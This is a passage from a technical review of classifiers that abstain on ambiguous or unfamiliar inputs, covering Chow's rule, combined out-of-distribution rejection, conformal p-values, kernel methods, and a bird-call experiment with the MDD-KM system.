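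A single threshold on the mixture density can reject ordinary members of rare classes. If only 1% of the recordings are great tits, the formula multiplies their density by 0.01, so an ordinary great tit may fall below a threshold that every ordinary blackbird exceeds. A separate threshold for each class avoids this.

### One rule for both kinds of input

A classifier could apply both rejects one after the other, but someone would still have to choose the two thresholds, and the best choice for one depends on the other. Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023), in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, derive the optimal combination. The derivation needs four quantities:

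- π is the share of OOD inputs among everything the classifier will meet.
- r(x) is the chance of error at x if the input is familiar, the same quantity as in Chow's rule.
- g(x) = p_out(x) / p_in(x) is the density of OOD inputs at x divided by the density of familiar ones.
- b is the extra cost of answering an OOD input instead of abstaining on it.

At a given x, answering costs (1 − π) p_in(x) r(x) + π p_out(x) b, and abstaining costs (1 − π) p_in(x) t. Dividing both by (1 − π) p_in(x) shows that the classifier should answer if

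r(x) + b · π/(1 − π) · g(x) ≤ t.

Without OOD inputs, π is zero and the rule reduces to Chow's rule. The table uses invented values with t = 0.2, b = 1 and π = 0.1, so the weight on g(x) is about 0.11.

| Recording | r(x) | g(x) | Left-hand side | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear blackbird song | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.03 | Answer |
| Shared whistle | 0.50 | 0.1 | 0.51 | Abstain |
| Nightjar | 0.01 | 20 | 2.23 | Abstain |
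| Faint blackbird song | 0.15 | 0.6 | 0.22 | Abstain |

The faint song would pass two separate tests, since its chance of error is below 0.2 and its OOD term is only 0.07, but the two values together exceed the penalty for abstaining.

Narasimhan, Menon and colleagues (2024), in *Plugin Estimators for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Detection*, reached an equivalent rule at about the same time. In their notation the classifier abstains if

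(1 − c_in − c_out) · (1 − maxᵢ P(i | x)) + c_out · g(x) > c_in,

where c_in is the cost of rejecting a familiar input and c_out the cost of accepting an OOD one. Setting c_out to zero gives Chow's rule, and setting c_in + c_out to 1 leaves a pure test on the density ratio. The authors describe the result as Chow's rule with a threshold that changes from input to input: the stranger the input, the more certain the classifier has to be. Because softmax can be falsely certain, a fixed threshold on its probabilities can do arbitrarily badly by comparison.

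Because costs and the OOD share are often unknown, Franc and colleagues also consider a developer who sets a minimum share of familiar inputs to answer and a maximum share of OOD inputs to answer, then minimises the error rate among the answers to familiar inputs. The best score is again r(x) + μg(x), where the two limits determine the weight μ. In their synthetic example, the classifier must answer at least 70% of familiar inputs and at most 20% of OOD ones. With g(x) alone, 15.7% of the answers to familiar inputs were wrong, compared with 13.3% with the best combination. No threshold on r(x) alone could meet both requirements. The gain from combining the scores is modest, and it comes from a case where both r(x) and g(x) are available.

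In practice g(x) is hard to estimate, because its numerator describes inputs that nobody has collected. Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024) prove in *SCOD* that familiar data alone cannot solve the combined problem in general. However many familiar samples a learning algorithm receives, it cannot guarantee a nearly optimal rule for every possible pair of familiar and OOD distributions, unless it has only one way of rejecting to choose from. Suppose the unknown birds are nightjars in one wood and starlings that imitate blackbirds in another. The training recordings of blackbirds and great tits are identical for both woods, but the best rule is different. Kernel methods avoid this limit by assuming that unknown inputs lie far from the training samples, which is true of the nightjars but not of the starlings, because their imitations resemble the blackbird recordings.

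Unlabelled recordings from where the recogniser will be used can replace part of the assumption. Their density divided by that of the training data is (1 − π) + π g(x), which increases with g(x). A second classifier, trained to distinguish these recordings from the training data, can estimate this ratio. The method Franc and colleagues (2024) built on this idea outperformed existing OOD detectors in their experiments.

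### What a kernel distance can replace

The kernel distance d_c(x) is neither r(x) nor g(x). If blackbirds make 90% of the shared whistles, answering "blackbird" has a 10% chance of error, so with t = 0.2 the recogniser should give that answer. The unregularised kernel distances are close to zero for both species, whatever the proportions, so a rule that abstains whenever two classes fit would wrongly abstain here. To apply Chow's rule, the recogniser needs class probabilities from another source, such as a softmax output or a count of labels among nearby samples.

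The smallest kernel distance over all classes is a better substitute for g(x). If OOD inputs become relatively more common as this distance grows, a threshold on the distance can accept the same inputs as a threshold on g(x), because only the order of the inputs matters. The combined rule also depends on the size of g(x). A density ratio has no upper limit, but with the usual kernel d_c(x) is at most 1, so its contribution to the sum cannot exceed the weight μ. If the recogniser is falsely certain about a nightjar, r(x) is practically zero, and it abstains only if μ is greater than t. Distances of 0.99 and 0.9999 also add nearly the same amount to the sum, though the density ratios behind them may differ enormously.

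Narasimhan and colleagues show that poor estimates raise the loss above that of the optimal rule by at most four times the average error in the class probabilities and in the density ratio, after rescaling the ratio to lie between 0 and 1. A raw kernel distance can be a poor estimate of this ratio even if it ranks inputs perfectly. A developer with unlabelled recordings from the field could convert the distance into a density ratio by comparing how often each distance occurs in those recordings and in held-out familiar ones.

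### A p-value for each class

Another approach needs only the ranking of the scores. Hechtlinger, Póczos and Wasserman (2019), in *Cautious Deep Learning*, test each class separately and output the set of classes that pass. As before, an input is unknown if no class passes and ambiguous if several do.

The tests use conformal prediction, a technique that compares a new input with samples whose class is known. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, give the formula for a single class. With kernel distances, the procedure for class c has four steps:

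1. Divide the samples of the class into a fitting set and a calibration set of n_c samples.
2. Use the fitting set to compute the kernel distance of every calibration sample.
3. For a new input x, count the calibration samples whose distance is at least d_c(x), and compute p_c(x) = (1 + count) / (n_c + 1).
4. Exclude the class if p_c(x) is at most α, for example 0.05, and keep it otherwise.

The next table shows invented p-values for a recogniser with 99 calibration recordings of each species.

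| Recording | p for blackbird | p for great tit | Classes kept at α = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackbird song | 0.55 | 0.01 | Blackbird |
| Shared whistle | 0.62 | 0.48 | Both |
| Nightjar | 0.01 | 0.01 | None |
| Unusual blackbird song | 0.04 | 0.01 | None |

If a new recording is a blackbird and comes from the same source as the calibration recordings, its distance is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so it is among the most distant 5% at most 5% of the time. This holds for any distribution of blackbird songs and any number of samples. A blackbird can get an empty set only if the test excludes its own class, so at most 5% of blackbirds look unknown, like the one in the last row.

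Kernel distances fit this procedure well. Replacing d_c(x) with its square or logarithm doesn't change any p-value, so the scores need not be probabilities or densities. Each class is compared only with its own samples, so differences in spread between classes don't matter, and a developer can add a species without retraining for the others. Hechtlinger and colleagues similarly point out that a density estimate can be far from the true density as long as it puts inputs in roughly the right order.

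Sets built from class probabilities behave differently. If the recogniser keeps every class with a probability of at least 0.6, the shared whistle gets an empty set and the second nightjar recording gets "blackbird". Hechtlinger and colleagues observe that an empty set is most likely where all the probabilities are equal, which is where the classifier should have kept every class. Le Capitaine and Frélicot (2012), in *A family of measures for best top-n class-selective decision rules*, likewise find that distance-based scores make it easier to separate the two kinds of reject, because these scores need not sum to one.

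### How many calibration samples a class needs

The smallest p-value a class with n_c calibration samples can give is 1/(n_c + 1), which occurs when the input is more distant than all of them. Excluding a class at the 5% level requires a p-value of at most 0.05, so the class needs at least 19 calibration samples. Some versions need more because they keep a class whose p-value equals the threshold. The algorithm in *Prediction and outlier detection in classification problems* (Guan and Tibshirani, 2019) also rounds the threshold down, and with α = 0.05 it can't exclude a class that has fewer than 39 calibration samples.

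If the recogniser has only ten calibration recordings of a third species, which is too few, it includes that species in the set for every input, even nightjars, so the set is never empty. The developer can raise α to 0.1, which lowers the minimum to nine samples but doubles the share of class members that may be wrongly excluded.

The original form of conformal prediction avoids dividing the samples. It adds the new input to the class, computes a score for each sample from all the others, and ranks the new input among them. All the samples then count towards the 19. This is usually slow because the model has to be refitted for every input, but for unregularised kernel distances, the leave-one-out identity given earlier makes refitting unnecessary. The kernel settings must come from other data, or the new input must influence them in the same way as the old samples do.

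Small calibration sets also make the guarantee less dependable. Bates and colleagues stress that it holds on average over all the calibration sets a developer might have drawn. With 19 samples, the test excludes a member if it is more distant than all of them. The true exclusion rate exceeds 10% with probability 0.9¹⁹, or about 0.14, so roughly one developer in seven would wrongly exclude more than twice the intended 5% of members. Bates and colleagues construct adjusted p-values that hold for a chosen proportion of developers, such as 90%, but these may detect fewer outliers.

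The guarantee also no longer holds if the new inputs come from a different source than the calibration data. For example, if all the calibration recordings come from open gardens, the test may wrongly exclude blackbirds recorded through a closed window far more than 5% of the time.

### No promise about unknown inputs

The calculation limits how often the classifier excludes true members of a class, but not how often it accepts unknown inputs such as nightjars. Even p-values drawn at random would satisfy the limit, though they would exclude only 5% of nightjars, the same rate as for blackbirds. Lowering α excludes fewer true members but also accepts more OOD inputs. Adding classes also makes acceptance more likely, because an OOD input gets a non-empty set if it passes any one of the tests, and with 1,000 classes it has 1,000 chances.

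Hechtlinger and colleagues tried their method on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, with a kernel density estimate for each class. At α = 0.5, the predicted set of classes included the true class about half the time. It held 2.7 classes on average and was empty for a quarter of the photographs. All 11 Jackson Pollock paintings they tested got an empty set at this level, while an ordinary network assigned seven of them to classes such as "ant" or "spider web" with a probability above one half. This result is less impressive given that the same setting excludes the right class for about half of the genuine photographs. At α = 0.01, all 100 images of random noise also got an empty set, but noise is an easy case.

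Guan and Tibshirani show how much detection can vary under the same guarantee. They simulated two classes with ten features, of which only the first separates the classes. The outliers differ from both classes in the second feature. Three methods, all calibrated at α = 0.05, gave these results:

| Basis of the score | Outliers with an empty set | Familiar inputs given only the right class | True class kept (class 1, class 2) |
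|---|---|---|---|
| Density of each class | 46% | 57% | 96%, 97% |
| Probability of each class | 20% | 94% | 94%, 95% |
| Comparison with unlabelled test data | 84% | 95% | 96%, 97% |

The probability-based method learns to ignore the second feature because it doesn't help tell the classes apart, so the method misses most of the outliers. The density-based method gives all ten features equal weight, and the uninformative ones obscure both differences. A kernel distance with a single length-scale has the same weakness, because each class's score doesn't depend on where the other classes lie.

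The third method, BCOPS (balanced and conformal optimized prediction sets), trains one classifier per class to distinguish that class's samples from the unlabelled test data, and uses the classifier's output as the score. Each classifier therefore concentrates on features that separate its class from everything else in the test data, including the outliers. However, a developer must first collect unlabelled test data, and collect it again when the outliers change.

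Guan and Tibshirani also estimate the detection rate without labelled outliers. Suppose 900 of 1,000 new recordings are of familiar species, and earlier tests show that 5% of familiar recordings get an empty set. Familiar recordings then account for 45 empty sets. If there are 125 in total, the other 80 must come from the 100 unknown recordings, so the detection rate is 80%. The figure of 900 is also an estimate, and it assumes that outliers never occur where a known class is dense. Starlings imitating blackbirds would be counted as blackbirds, which would make the estimated detection rate too high.

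When unknowns are rare, most alarms can be false. Among 10,000 recordings with ten nightjars, a 5% test can wrongly flag about 500 familiar birds, so at least 98% of the alarms would be false. Bates and colleagues prove that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard method that tightens the threshold to limit the expected share of alarms that are false, remains valid for these p-values even though they all depend on the same calibration samples. Fisher's test, which combines many p-values to check whether a batch contains any outliers, is not valid here. At a nominal error rate of 5%, with three times as many new inputs as calibration samples, its real error rate approaches 20.5% as both numbers grow.

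### Separate error limits for each class

A single limit on the overall error rate can hide poor performance on a difficult class. *SCRIB* (Lin, Glass and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of N1, a stage of light sleep that is hard to recognise from brain recordings. A classifier can meet an overall limit by abstaining on nearly all of N1, even though doctors are particularly interested in it. *SCRIB* sets a threshold on each class's probability so that the error rate on the members of that class the classifier answers stays near the class's own target. The classifier abstains if more than one class passes its threshold. Because the scores are probabilities, this method handles ambiguous inputs but not unknown ones.

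In *Classification with Abstention Under Class-Conditional Error Constraints*, Kalan, Deng and Hamidi (2026) work out how much data such a task requires when there are two classes. The classifier learns one region of the feature space per class and abstains where the regions overlap. Each region may miss at most a set share of its own class, such as 5% of blackbirds and 1% of great tits, and the aim is to make the overlap as rare as possible within those limits. With n samples, the gap between the abstention rate of the learned regions and that of the best possible ones shrinks like √(d/n), apart from logarithmic factors, where d is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the permitted regions are. Halving the gap takes about four times as many samples. Kalan et al. also prove that no method can do substantially better on every distribution.

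A classifier needs some slack in meeting the limits. For certain distributions, it never abstains if it uses the best pair of regions that just meets both limits. But any fixed pair that does strictly better than both limits overlaps everywhere, so the classifier abstains on every input. Kalan and colleagues solve this by occasionally choosing at random to accept every input for a class, which meets the limits on average.

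An input outside both regions goes to class 0 by convention, so the classifier would label the nightjar a blackbird or a great tit, depending on which is class 0. A developer could report such an input as unknown instead without breaking either limit, because Kalan and colleagues already count a member outside its own region as an error. But the regions would make a poor OOD detector, because the method penalises overlap only where familiar inputs occur, and a region can therefore extend indefinitely into empty space. Kernel distances stay high there, at least when the length-scale is suitable, so they give each region an outer boundary.

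### Deferring to one of several experts

Chow's rule gives abstention a fixed cost, but the cost of handing an input to a person depends on the person and the input. *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (Mao, 2025) treats abstention as the special case of deferral with a single expert and a constant cost. In general, the system should choose the option with the lowest expected cost, counting both the cost of consulting the expert and the chance that the expert is wrong.

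Suppose the recogniser has a 30% chance of error on a noisy song, and an ornithologist has a 10% chance but charges a fee that adds 0.05 to the expected loss. Deferring is better because its expected loss is 0.15, compared with 0.30 for the recogniser. For the shared whistle, an ornithologist who hears only the same recording also has a 50% chance of error. Deferring then has an expected loss of 0.55, compared with 0.50 for guessing. A rule based only on the recogniser's uncertainty would defer the whistle before the noisy song.

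Learning such a rule from examples is difficult because the loss jumps whenever a decision changes, so the usual training methods, which follow slopes, cannot minimise it directly. Researchers instead minimise a smoother substitute, called a surrogate loss, and need to know that a good result on the surrogate means a good result on the original loss. Mao proves bounds that establish this link for several new families of surrogate losses, and the bounds apply to the specific family of models in use. Some cover training the classifier and the deferral rule together. Others cover a two-stage approach that keeps an existing classifier and learns only when to defer, which suits a network already in service.

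Learning when to defer can do better than setting a threshold on confidence. Mao cites Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri (2016), who argued that such thresholds are generally suboptimal unless the classifier is already the best possible one. But a learned rule depends on examples of where each expert does well. Training recordings that contain only blackbirds and great tits, for example, provide no evidence that an ornithologist can recognise nightjars.

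## Experiments with few training samples

Kalantari and colleagues tested MDD-KM on the calls of two North American birds, the Carolina chickadee and the tufted titmouse. The calls consist of short units called notes, which biologists label with letters. The system was trained on two examples each of three kinds of note (titmouse D, titmouse F and chickadee Z). It then had to find these notes in a long recording and reject five kinds it had not been trained on.

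Such tests are unusual in the field. Most automated classifiers of animal sounds still choose from a fixed list (Ghani, Eversteijn and colleagues, 2026, *ChiroEcho*), and interest in handling unfamiliar species is recent.

The collection held 56 labelled notes. In each run, the researchers drew two notes of each known kind at random for training and joined the other 50 in random order, with no silence in between. Of these 50, 19 belonged to the known kinds and 31 to the unknown ones. The researchers repeated the experiment with 50 random seeds.

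### From sound to class scores

The system cuts the recording into overlapping windows of 96 audio samples, about 4.4 milliseconds each, with a new window every 2.2 milliseconds. A cosine transform turns each window into 96 numbers that describe how strong the different frequencies are.

A hierarchical linear dynamical system then smooths these numbers over time. Its three layers hold 96, 24 and 12 numbers. Each layer summarises the one below and changes more slowly. A Kalman filter updates the layers at every window by weighing the previous state's prediction against the new measurement. The researchers set the connections between layers by hand, because fitting them to six notes would risk overfitting. The 12 numbers in the top layer are the features.

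MDD-KM computes a kernel distance from these features to each of the three classes at every window, so each window of a training note is a sample. The decision rules assume that a note lasts at least 35 windows, so two notes give each class at least 70 training samples. But these samples show little of how a bird's notes vary, because they all come from the same two notes.

### From scores to decisions

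The system converts each kernel distance d into a score of −½ log d, so that higher means a better fit. A distance of 1 becomes 0, and a distance of 0.01 becomes 2.3. It then makes its decisions in six steps:

1. Set every score below a threshold τ to zero.
2. Discard any run of non-zero scores shorter than 35 windows, about 76 milliseconds.
3. If one class has the highest score for more than 60 windows, about 131 milliseconds, assign that stretch to the class.
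4. In the stretches that remain, replace each class's scores with their average over the stretch.
5. Give each window the class with the highest score.
6. Remove any decision that lasts less than 35 windows and call that stretch unknown.

The threshold is τ = 1.8/μ, where μ is the highest score that the method gives to its own training samples. Kalantari and colleagues do not explain the formula or the value 1.8, and it is odd that a closer fit to the training samples makes the threshold more lenient. The threshold also depends on σ², a regularising constant meant to keep the matrix invertible. For an isolated training sample, σ² = 10⁻⁴ gives a μ of about 4.6, and the system then accepts distances up to 0.46. With σ² = 10⁻⁸, μ doubles and the limit rises to 0.68, so the choice of σ² can change which notes the system rejects.

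### Results

The experiments compared the method with the possibilistic nearest-neighbour classifier (PKNN), which also gives each class a score without forcing the scores to sum to one. PKNN used the same features and decision steps, with a fixed threshold of 0.0015. The F-score measures performance by combining the share of detections that are right with the share of true cases found. The macro F-score is the unweighted average of the F-scores for each category, so a rare note counts as much as a common one. The table shows averages over the 50 runs.

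| Unit and method | Titmouse D | Titmouse F | Chickadee Z | Unknown | Macro F-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows, MDD-KM | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Windows, PKNN | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Whole notes, MDD-KM | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.95 | – | 0.91 |
| Whole notes, PKNN | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.96 | – | 0.90 |

The difference is statistically significant for windows (p = .003) but not for whole notes (p = .386). Scoring by window penalises a system that detects a note late or drops it early, and this system detected every note with a delay. Part of MDD-KM's lead may therefore come from locating the edges of notes a little better, which matters less for counting birds.

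In the run that the researchers illustrate note by note, the system rejected all 31 unknown notes, labelled 18 of the 19 known notes correctly, and rejected the other known note, a titmouse D. These counts give a macro F-score of 0.99 on whole notes, compared with an average of 0.91, so this run went better than most. Even if the 31 unknown notes were independent samples, rejecting all of them would be compatible with a true acceptance rate for unknown notes of up to about 9%.

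All 50 runs reuse the same 56 notes, and the four chickadee Z notes allow only six different training pairs. A low p-value therefore means only that the lead is unlikely to come from the random choice of training notes within this collection. It doesn't show whether the lead would hold for other birds or microphones.

### How much the decision rules contribute

Kalantari and colleagues evaluated the whole system because they knew of no measure for the raw scores of a multiclass method, so it is hard to attribute the result to the kernel distance. If an unknown note resembles a titmouse D for 60 milliseconds, the scores are wrong for that stretch, but the minimum-duration rule removes the error. They tested neither method without the rules, and the thresholds, which were set separately for each method, could easily produce a difference of 0.02.

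*Hierarchical Linear Dynamical System for Representing Notes from Recorded Audio* (Kalantari, Principe and Sieving, 2022) describes an earlier version of the system, whose results show how much performance can depend on parts of the system other than the score. It used the same collection, again with two training notes per class, and labelled all 19 known notes correctly but accepted 8 of the 31 unknown ones, including five chickadee D notes that it took for titmouse notes. That version had a fourth layer, which reduced the features to two numbers per window, and a minimum duration of only 20 windows. It also combined the scores of separate one-class models.

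Kalantari and colleagues suggested in that paper that more numbers in the top layer, or more expert knowledge in the decision steps, might prevent the errors on chickadee D notes. The MDD-KM system has both, and a new scoring method, so the drop from eight false acceptances to none has at least three possible causes. Kalantari and colleagues had confirmed the earlier settings on training data alone. If the errors on the D notes then guided the redesign, the later system was partly fitted to its own test set.

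The experiment also lacks a classifier whose probabilities sum to one, even though Kalantari and colleagues motivate MDD-KM by the failure of such probabilities. A classifier of this kind might not have failed. In the Zambezi Valley audit in *A richness-sensitive Acoustic Biodiversity Index from species-level detections*, the median highest softmax probability was 0.82 on familiar material and 0.19 on 720 windows from the valley.

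The recordings were also easy, made one metre from the bird and nearly free of noise. The 2022 paper includes a small noise test with trumpet notes. After training on three notes, the system rejected all 32 others when the recordings were clean. With a little added noise, it misclassified a high C sharp as an E, and at the highest noise level it could barely tell the three known notes apart. *Bird-Call Recognition Across Distance* (2026) tested BirdNET on excerpts from 20 species at distances from 1 to 48 feet. BirdNET identified 19 or 20 of them at every distance up to 24 feet (about seven metres). That test included no unknown species, but MDD-KM has no comparable result at any distance.

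Someone with two recordings per class would now probably start from the features of a pretrained sound model. According to *Perch 2.0* (2025), practitioners with little or no labelled data often use such models, so its evaluation keeps the pretrained network fixed. These features helped in the audit's benchmark, which has 1,216 calls in 24 classes, with 34 to 100 calls per class. A simple classifier on BirdNET's features reached a macro F-score of 0.75, compared with 0.56 for a random forest on summary statistics of the sound spectrum.

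### The alarm note

The experiment did not measure whether MDD-KM recognises ambiguous inputs. The system can output only one of the three notes or "unknown". If a stretch fits two classes well, the third and fifth steps keep the higher score and discard the fact that both were high.

The collection did contain suitable material. Chickadees and titmice both give a Z note when a hawk is about to attack, and Kalantari and colleagues write in the 2022 paper that the two versions should be indistinguishable. The earlier system took three of the four titmouse Z notes for chickadee Z notes, a confusion they call "desired". The MDD-KM paper treats the titmouse Z as an unknown note, so rejecting it counts as correct. The illustrated run rejected all four, which would be a disappointing result by the 2022 paper's standard.

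If the two versions are indistinguishable, a system that accepts chickadee Z notes should also accept the titmouse ones. Perhaps they differ in ways that affect the features but don't matter to the birds, or perhaps the chickadee recordings resemble each other because they come from one individual. Four notes of each are too few to tell. A direct test would have been to train the system on both versions and check whether new Z notes score highly for both classes.

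### One-class support vector machines and CONSUM

Kernel methods for rejecting unknown inputs are much older than MDD-KM. Schölkopf, Williamson and colleagues (1999), in *Support Vector Method for Novelty Detection*, introduced the one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around the samples of a single class. The user chooses a number ν between 0 and 1, and the method looks for a simple region that new members of the class fall outside with probability ν. The region consists of the inputs for which

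f(x) = Σ αᵢ k(xᵢ, x) − ρ

is positive. The weights αᵢ are zero for most samples if the data allow it, so only a few samples, the support vectors, define the boundary. The offset ρ determines how similar to them an input must be.

In the earlier four-sample example, class A has samples at 0 and 1. By symmetry, each has a weight of one half, and the boundary passes through both, so ρ = 0.68. An input at 0.5 gets f = 0.09 and lies inside class A's region. The midpoint between the classes, at 1.5, scores −0.24 for both classes, and an input at 6 scores −0.68 for both. With one machine per class, the midpoint lies inside neither region and counts as unknown.

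Fitting the machines independently gives no control over how much their regions overlap. *Combination of One-Class Support Vector Machines for Classification with Reject Option* (Hanczar and Sebag, 2014) proposes CONSUM, which combines the machines for two classes in a single optimisation problem. The problem has a quadratic objective and constraints, and Hanczar and Sebag solve it by adapting sequential minimal optimisation, a standard algorithm that adjusts a few weights at a time.

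CONSUM was designed for both ambiguous inputs and outliers. According to Hanczar and Sebag, most work on rejection at the time ignored outliers. They tested CONSUM on artificial and real-world datasets, examined how sensitive it is to its settings, and concluded that it was superior to the alternatives. In the abstract, they make this claim for the combined task and give no separate figures for each kind of input. A good combined result can hide poor performance on one kind, especially if that kind is rare in the test data.

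The performance of the underlying one-class support vector machines can also vary widely between datasets. *Decomposing one-class support vector machine into an ensemble* (2026) compares the standard machine with ensembles of machines trained on one sample each. When the majority class was the known one, the standard machine scored 97.7 out of 100 on a dataset of car evaluations but 21.6 on handwritten digits. An ensemble that takes the maximum over its members raised the digit score to 90.9, but it scored only 41.7 on a dataset of bacterial proteins, compared with 77 for the standard machine. Good results on one small dataset, whether of digits or bird notes, are therefore weak evidence of how well a method will work on another.

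### Kernel null-space novelty detection

*Kernel Null Space Methods for Novelty Detection* (Bodesheim, Freytag and colleagues, 2013) presents a method that uses all the labelled samples at once, rather than scoring each class separately. The method looks for directions in the kernel's feature space along which all samples of a class have the same position, while different classes have different positions. If the samples are linearly independent in that space, C classes have C − 1 such directions. These directions span a space in which all training samples of a class share a single point.

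The method applies the same projection to a new input and uses the distance to the nearest class point as its novelty score. If that distance exceeds a threshold, the method labels the input unknown. It has no settings apart from those of the kernel. Training time grows with the cube of the number of training samples, as in other kernel methods, and adding a class requires recomputing the projection for all classes.

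In the four-sample example, the projection gives an ambiguous input and a distant one the same novelty score. With two classes there is only one direction, which can be scaled so that class A lies at 1 and class B at −1. An input at 0.5, between the two samples of class A, projects to 1.29, so its novelty score is 0.29. The midpoint between the classes, at 1.5, projects to 0. The distant input at 6 also projects to 0, because its similarity to every sample is practically zero. Both therefore get a novelty score of 1, although the midpoint's kernel distance from each class is 0.36 and the distant input's is 1.00. With more classes, the two inputs can project to different points, but the novelty score still reduces each position to one number.

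Bodesheim and colleagues measured only how well the score separates known from unknown classes of photograph in the Caltech-256 and ImageNet image collections. They did not test ambiguous inputs, and they argue that rejecting an input because it lies between known classes contradicts the idea of novelty detection. They picked five or ten known classes at random and treated every other class as unknown. The Caltech-256 results are medians over 50 such choices. The ImageNet results are medians over 100, with 100 training photographs per known class. The features were counts of small visual patterns, the usual choice before neural networks became standard.

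One competing score was the predictive variance of a separate Gaussian process for each class. Kemmler, Rodner and Denzler proposed this score for single classes in *One-Class Classification with Gaussian Processes* (2010), and MDD-KM later used the same formula. The next table gives the median AUROC with an exponential kernel on the pattern counts, which was the better of the two kernels in most comparisons.

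| Known classes | Null space | Gaussian-process variance per class | One-class support vector machine per class | Ordinary support vector machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech-256, 5 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Caltech-256, 10 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| ImageNet, 5 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| ImageNet, 10 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.60 |

The null-space method won every comparison, with p below 10⁻⁵. Among the methods that model classes one at a time, the Gaussian-process variance did best. It did better with a model for each class than with one model for all classes (0.66 against 0.62 on Caltech-256 with five classes), which supports keeping the scores separate by class. But 0.58 to 0.66 is not far above chance. An ordinary support vector machine, which only learns to tell known classes apart, beat the variance in three of the four rows and came within 0.02 of it in the other.

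Essentially the same score that accompanied 31 correct rejections out of 31 in the bird experiment was poor at detecting unknown photographs. The photographs are more varied, their features were crude, and no duration rules were used to clean up the output. Kalantari and colleagues did not include the null-space method in their comparison, so it is unknown whether its advantage would carry over to bird notes.

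*Novelty Detection in MultiClass Scenarios with Incomplete Set of Class Labels* (2016) warns that with hundreds of known classes, the null-space method's requirement that each class map to a single point may use up too much of the freedom the projection needs to separate unknown inputs. Bodesheim and colleagues left problems of that size to future work. In their experiments, going from five to ten classes already lowered the method's AUROC by about 0.02 on both collections. The AUROC of the per-class Gaussian-process variance fell by slightly less than that on Caltech-256 and slightly more on ImageNet.

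## Experiments with kernel scores inside neural networks

Bodesheim and colleagues described photographs by counts of small visual patterns. A Gaussian-process score for each class, computed from those features, detected unknown photographs only slightly better than chance. Neural networks provide much better features, but they can discard information that would reveal an unknown input.

### Learned features and feature collapse

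The distance between two pictures' pixel values is a poor guide to whether they show the same thing. A small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. If each value runs from 0 to 1 and a cloud darkens a photograph of a blackbird by 0.1 throughout, the squared distance from the original is 3,072 × 0.01, or about 31. Repainting the beak might change only 60 values by 0.5 each, for a squared distance of 15. A kernel applied directly to the pixels would therefore rate the bird with the wrong beak as more similar to the original than the same bird in duller light.

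A network trained to classify can discard any information, such as brightness, that doesn't help to tell the known classes apart. This can cause feature collapse, in which the network maps different inputs to the same features. If a network separates blackbirds from great tits by pitch alone, a nightjar recording with a blackbird's pitch gets the features of a blackbird. No score calculated from those features can then detect the nightjar, because identical features give identical kernel distances, densities and nearest neighbours.

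Training labels cannot determine which features a network should keep. *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (Van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with two measurements that usually lie within a few units of zero, only the first of which affects the label. A new input has the values 1 and 1,000. If the second value is a medical measurement, a doctor would want a warning, but if it is the temperature on a distant planet, the classifier is right to ignore it. The training labels are the same in both cases.

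One remedy is to make distances between features follow distances between inputs, within limits:

K_L · ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ K_U · ‖x − x′‖,

where f(x) is the feature list and K_L and K_U are positive constants. The upper limit keeps the features smooth, so a tiny change in the input cannot move them far. The lower limit keeps them sensitive, so different inputs stay apart. Smoothness alone isn't enough, since a network that gives every input the same features is perfectly smooth.

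A network with fewer features than pixel values cannot satisfy the lower limit everywhere, because any continuous function from 3,072 dimensions to 512 maps some different inputs to the same point. Training can therefore make collapse less likely, but not impossible. The lower limit also partly brings back pixel distance, which learned features were supposed to replace, and it can reduce accuracy by making the network represent irrelevant changes.

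### DUQ's kernel value for each class

The method that van Amersfoort's group proposed is deterministic uncertainty quantification (DUQ). It removes the softmax layer and gives each class a kernel value,

K_c(x) = exp(−‖W_c f(x) − e_c‖² / (2nσ²)).

Here W_c is a learned matrix that transforms the features for class c, e_c is the centroid of the class, n is the number of values in the centroid, and σ is the length-scale. The centroid is a running average of the transformed features of the class's training samples. The classifier predicts the class with the highest kernel value. If even that value is low, no class fits the input well.

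MDD-KM compares an input with every training sample of a class, whereas DUQ compares it with one centroid per class. Using a single centroid avoids the matrix inverse, but it works only if training can gather each class around one point. Networks of this type date from the 1990s and were hard to train. Van Amersfoort and colleagues stabilised them by updating the centroids slowly and training each class against all the others. For each training sample, the loss adds −log K_c for the correct class and −log(1 − K_c) for every other class.

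To discourage feature collapse, they also add a gradient penalty:

λ · (‖∇ₓ Σ_c K_c(x)‖² − 1)².

The gradient ∇ₓ measures how quickly the sum of the kernel values changes as the input changes, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty is two-sided, so it raises gradients that are too small and lowers those that are too large. In a test with two-dimensional data, a one-sided penalty that only limited large gradients left regions far from any sample where the network was certain, and the two-sided penalty largely removed them. The researchers describe the explanation for its success as speculative. At each input the penalty acts along only one direction, so the features could in principle still collapse along the others.

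The DUQ experiments used two pairs of image collections. A network trained on Fashion-MNIST, small pictures of clothing, had to detect handwritten digits from MNIST. A network trained on CIFAR-10, photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle, had to detect house numbers from SVHN. The table gives the AUROC. An ensemble is a group of separately trained networks whose outputs are averaged.

| Detector | Clothing vs digits | CIFAR-10 vs house numbers |
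|---|---|---|
| One softmax network | 0.843 | 0.906 |
| Ensemble of five softmax networks | 0.861 | 0.933 |
| DUQ without gradient penalty | 0.948 | 0.861 |
| DUQ with gradient penalty | 0.955 | 0.927 |

On the clothing images, nearly all the improvement over softmax comes from the kernel output. On CIFAR-10, DUQ without the penalty does worse than an ordinary softmax network. Van Amersfoort and colleagues suspect that the photographs within each class vary so much that pulling them towards one centroid encourages collapse. With the penalty, DUQ does better than the softmax network, but its accuracy falls from 94.2% to 93.2% and a pass through the training data takes 103 seconds instead of 27. Once trained, DUQ takes about a quarter longer per input than a softmax network and is about four times faster than the ensemble.

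### Why DUQ confuses ambiguous and unknown inputs
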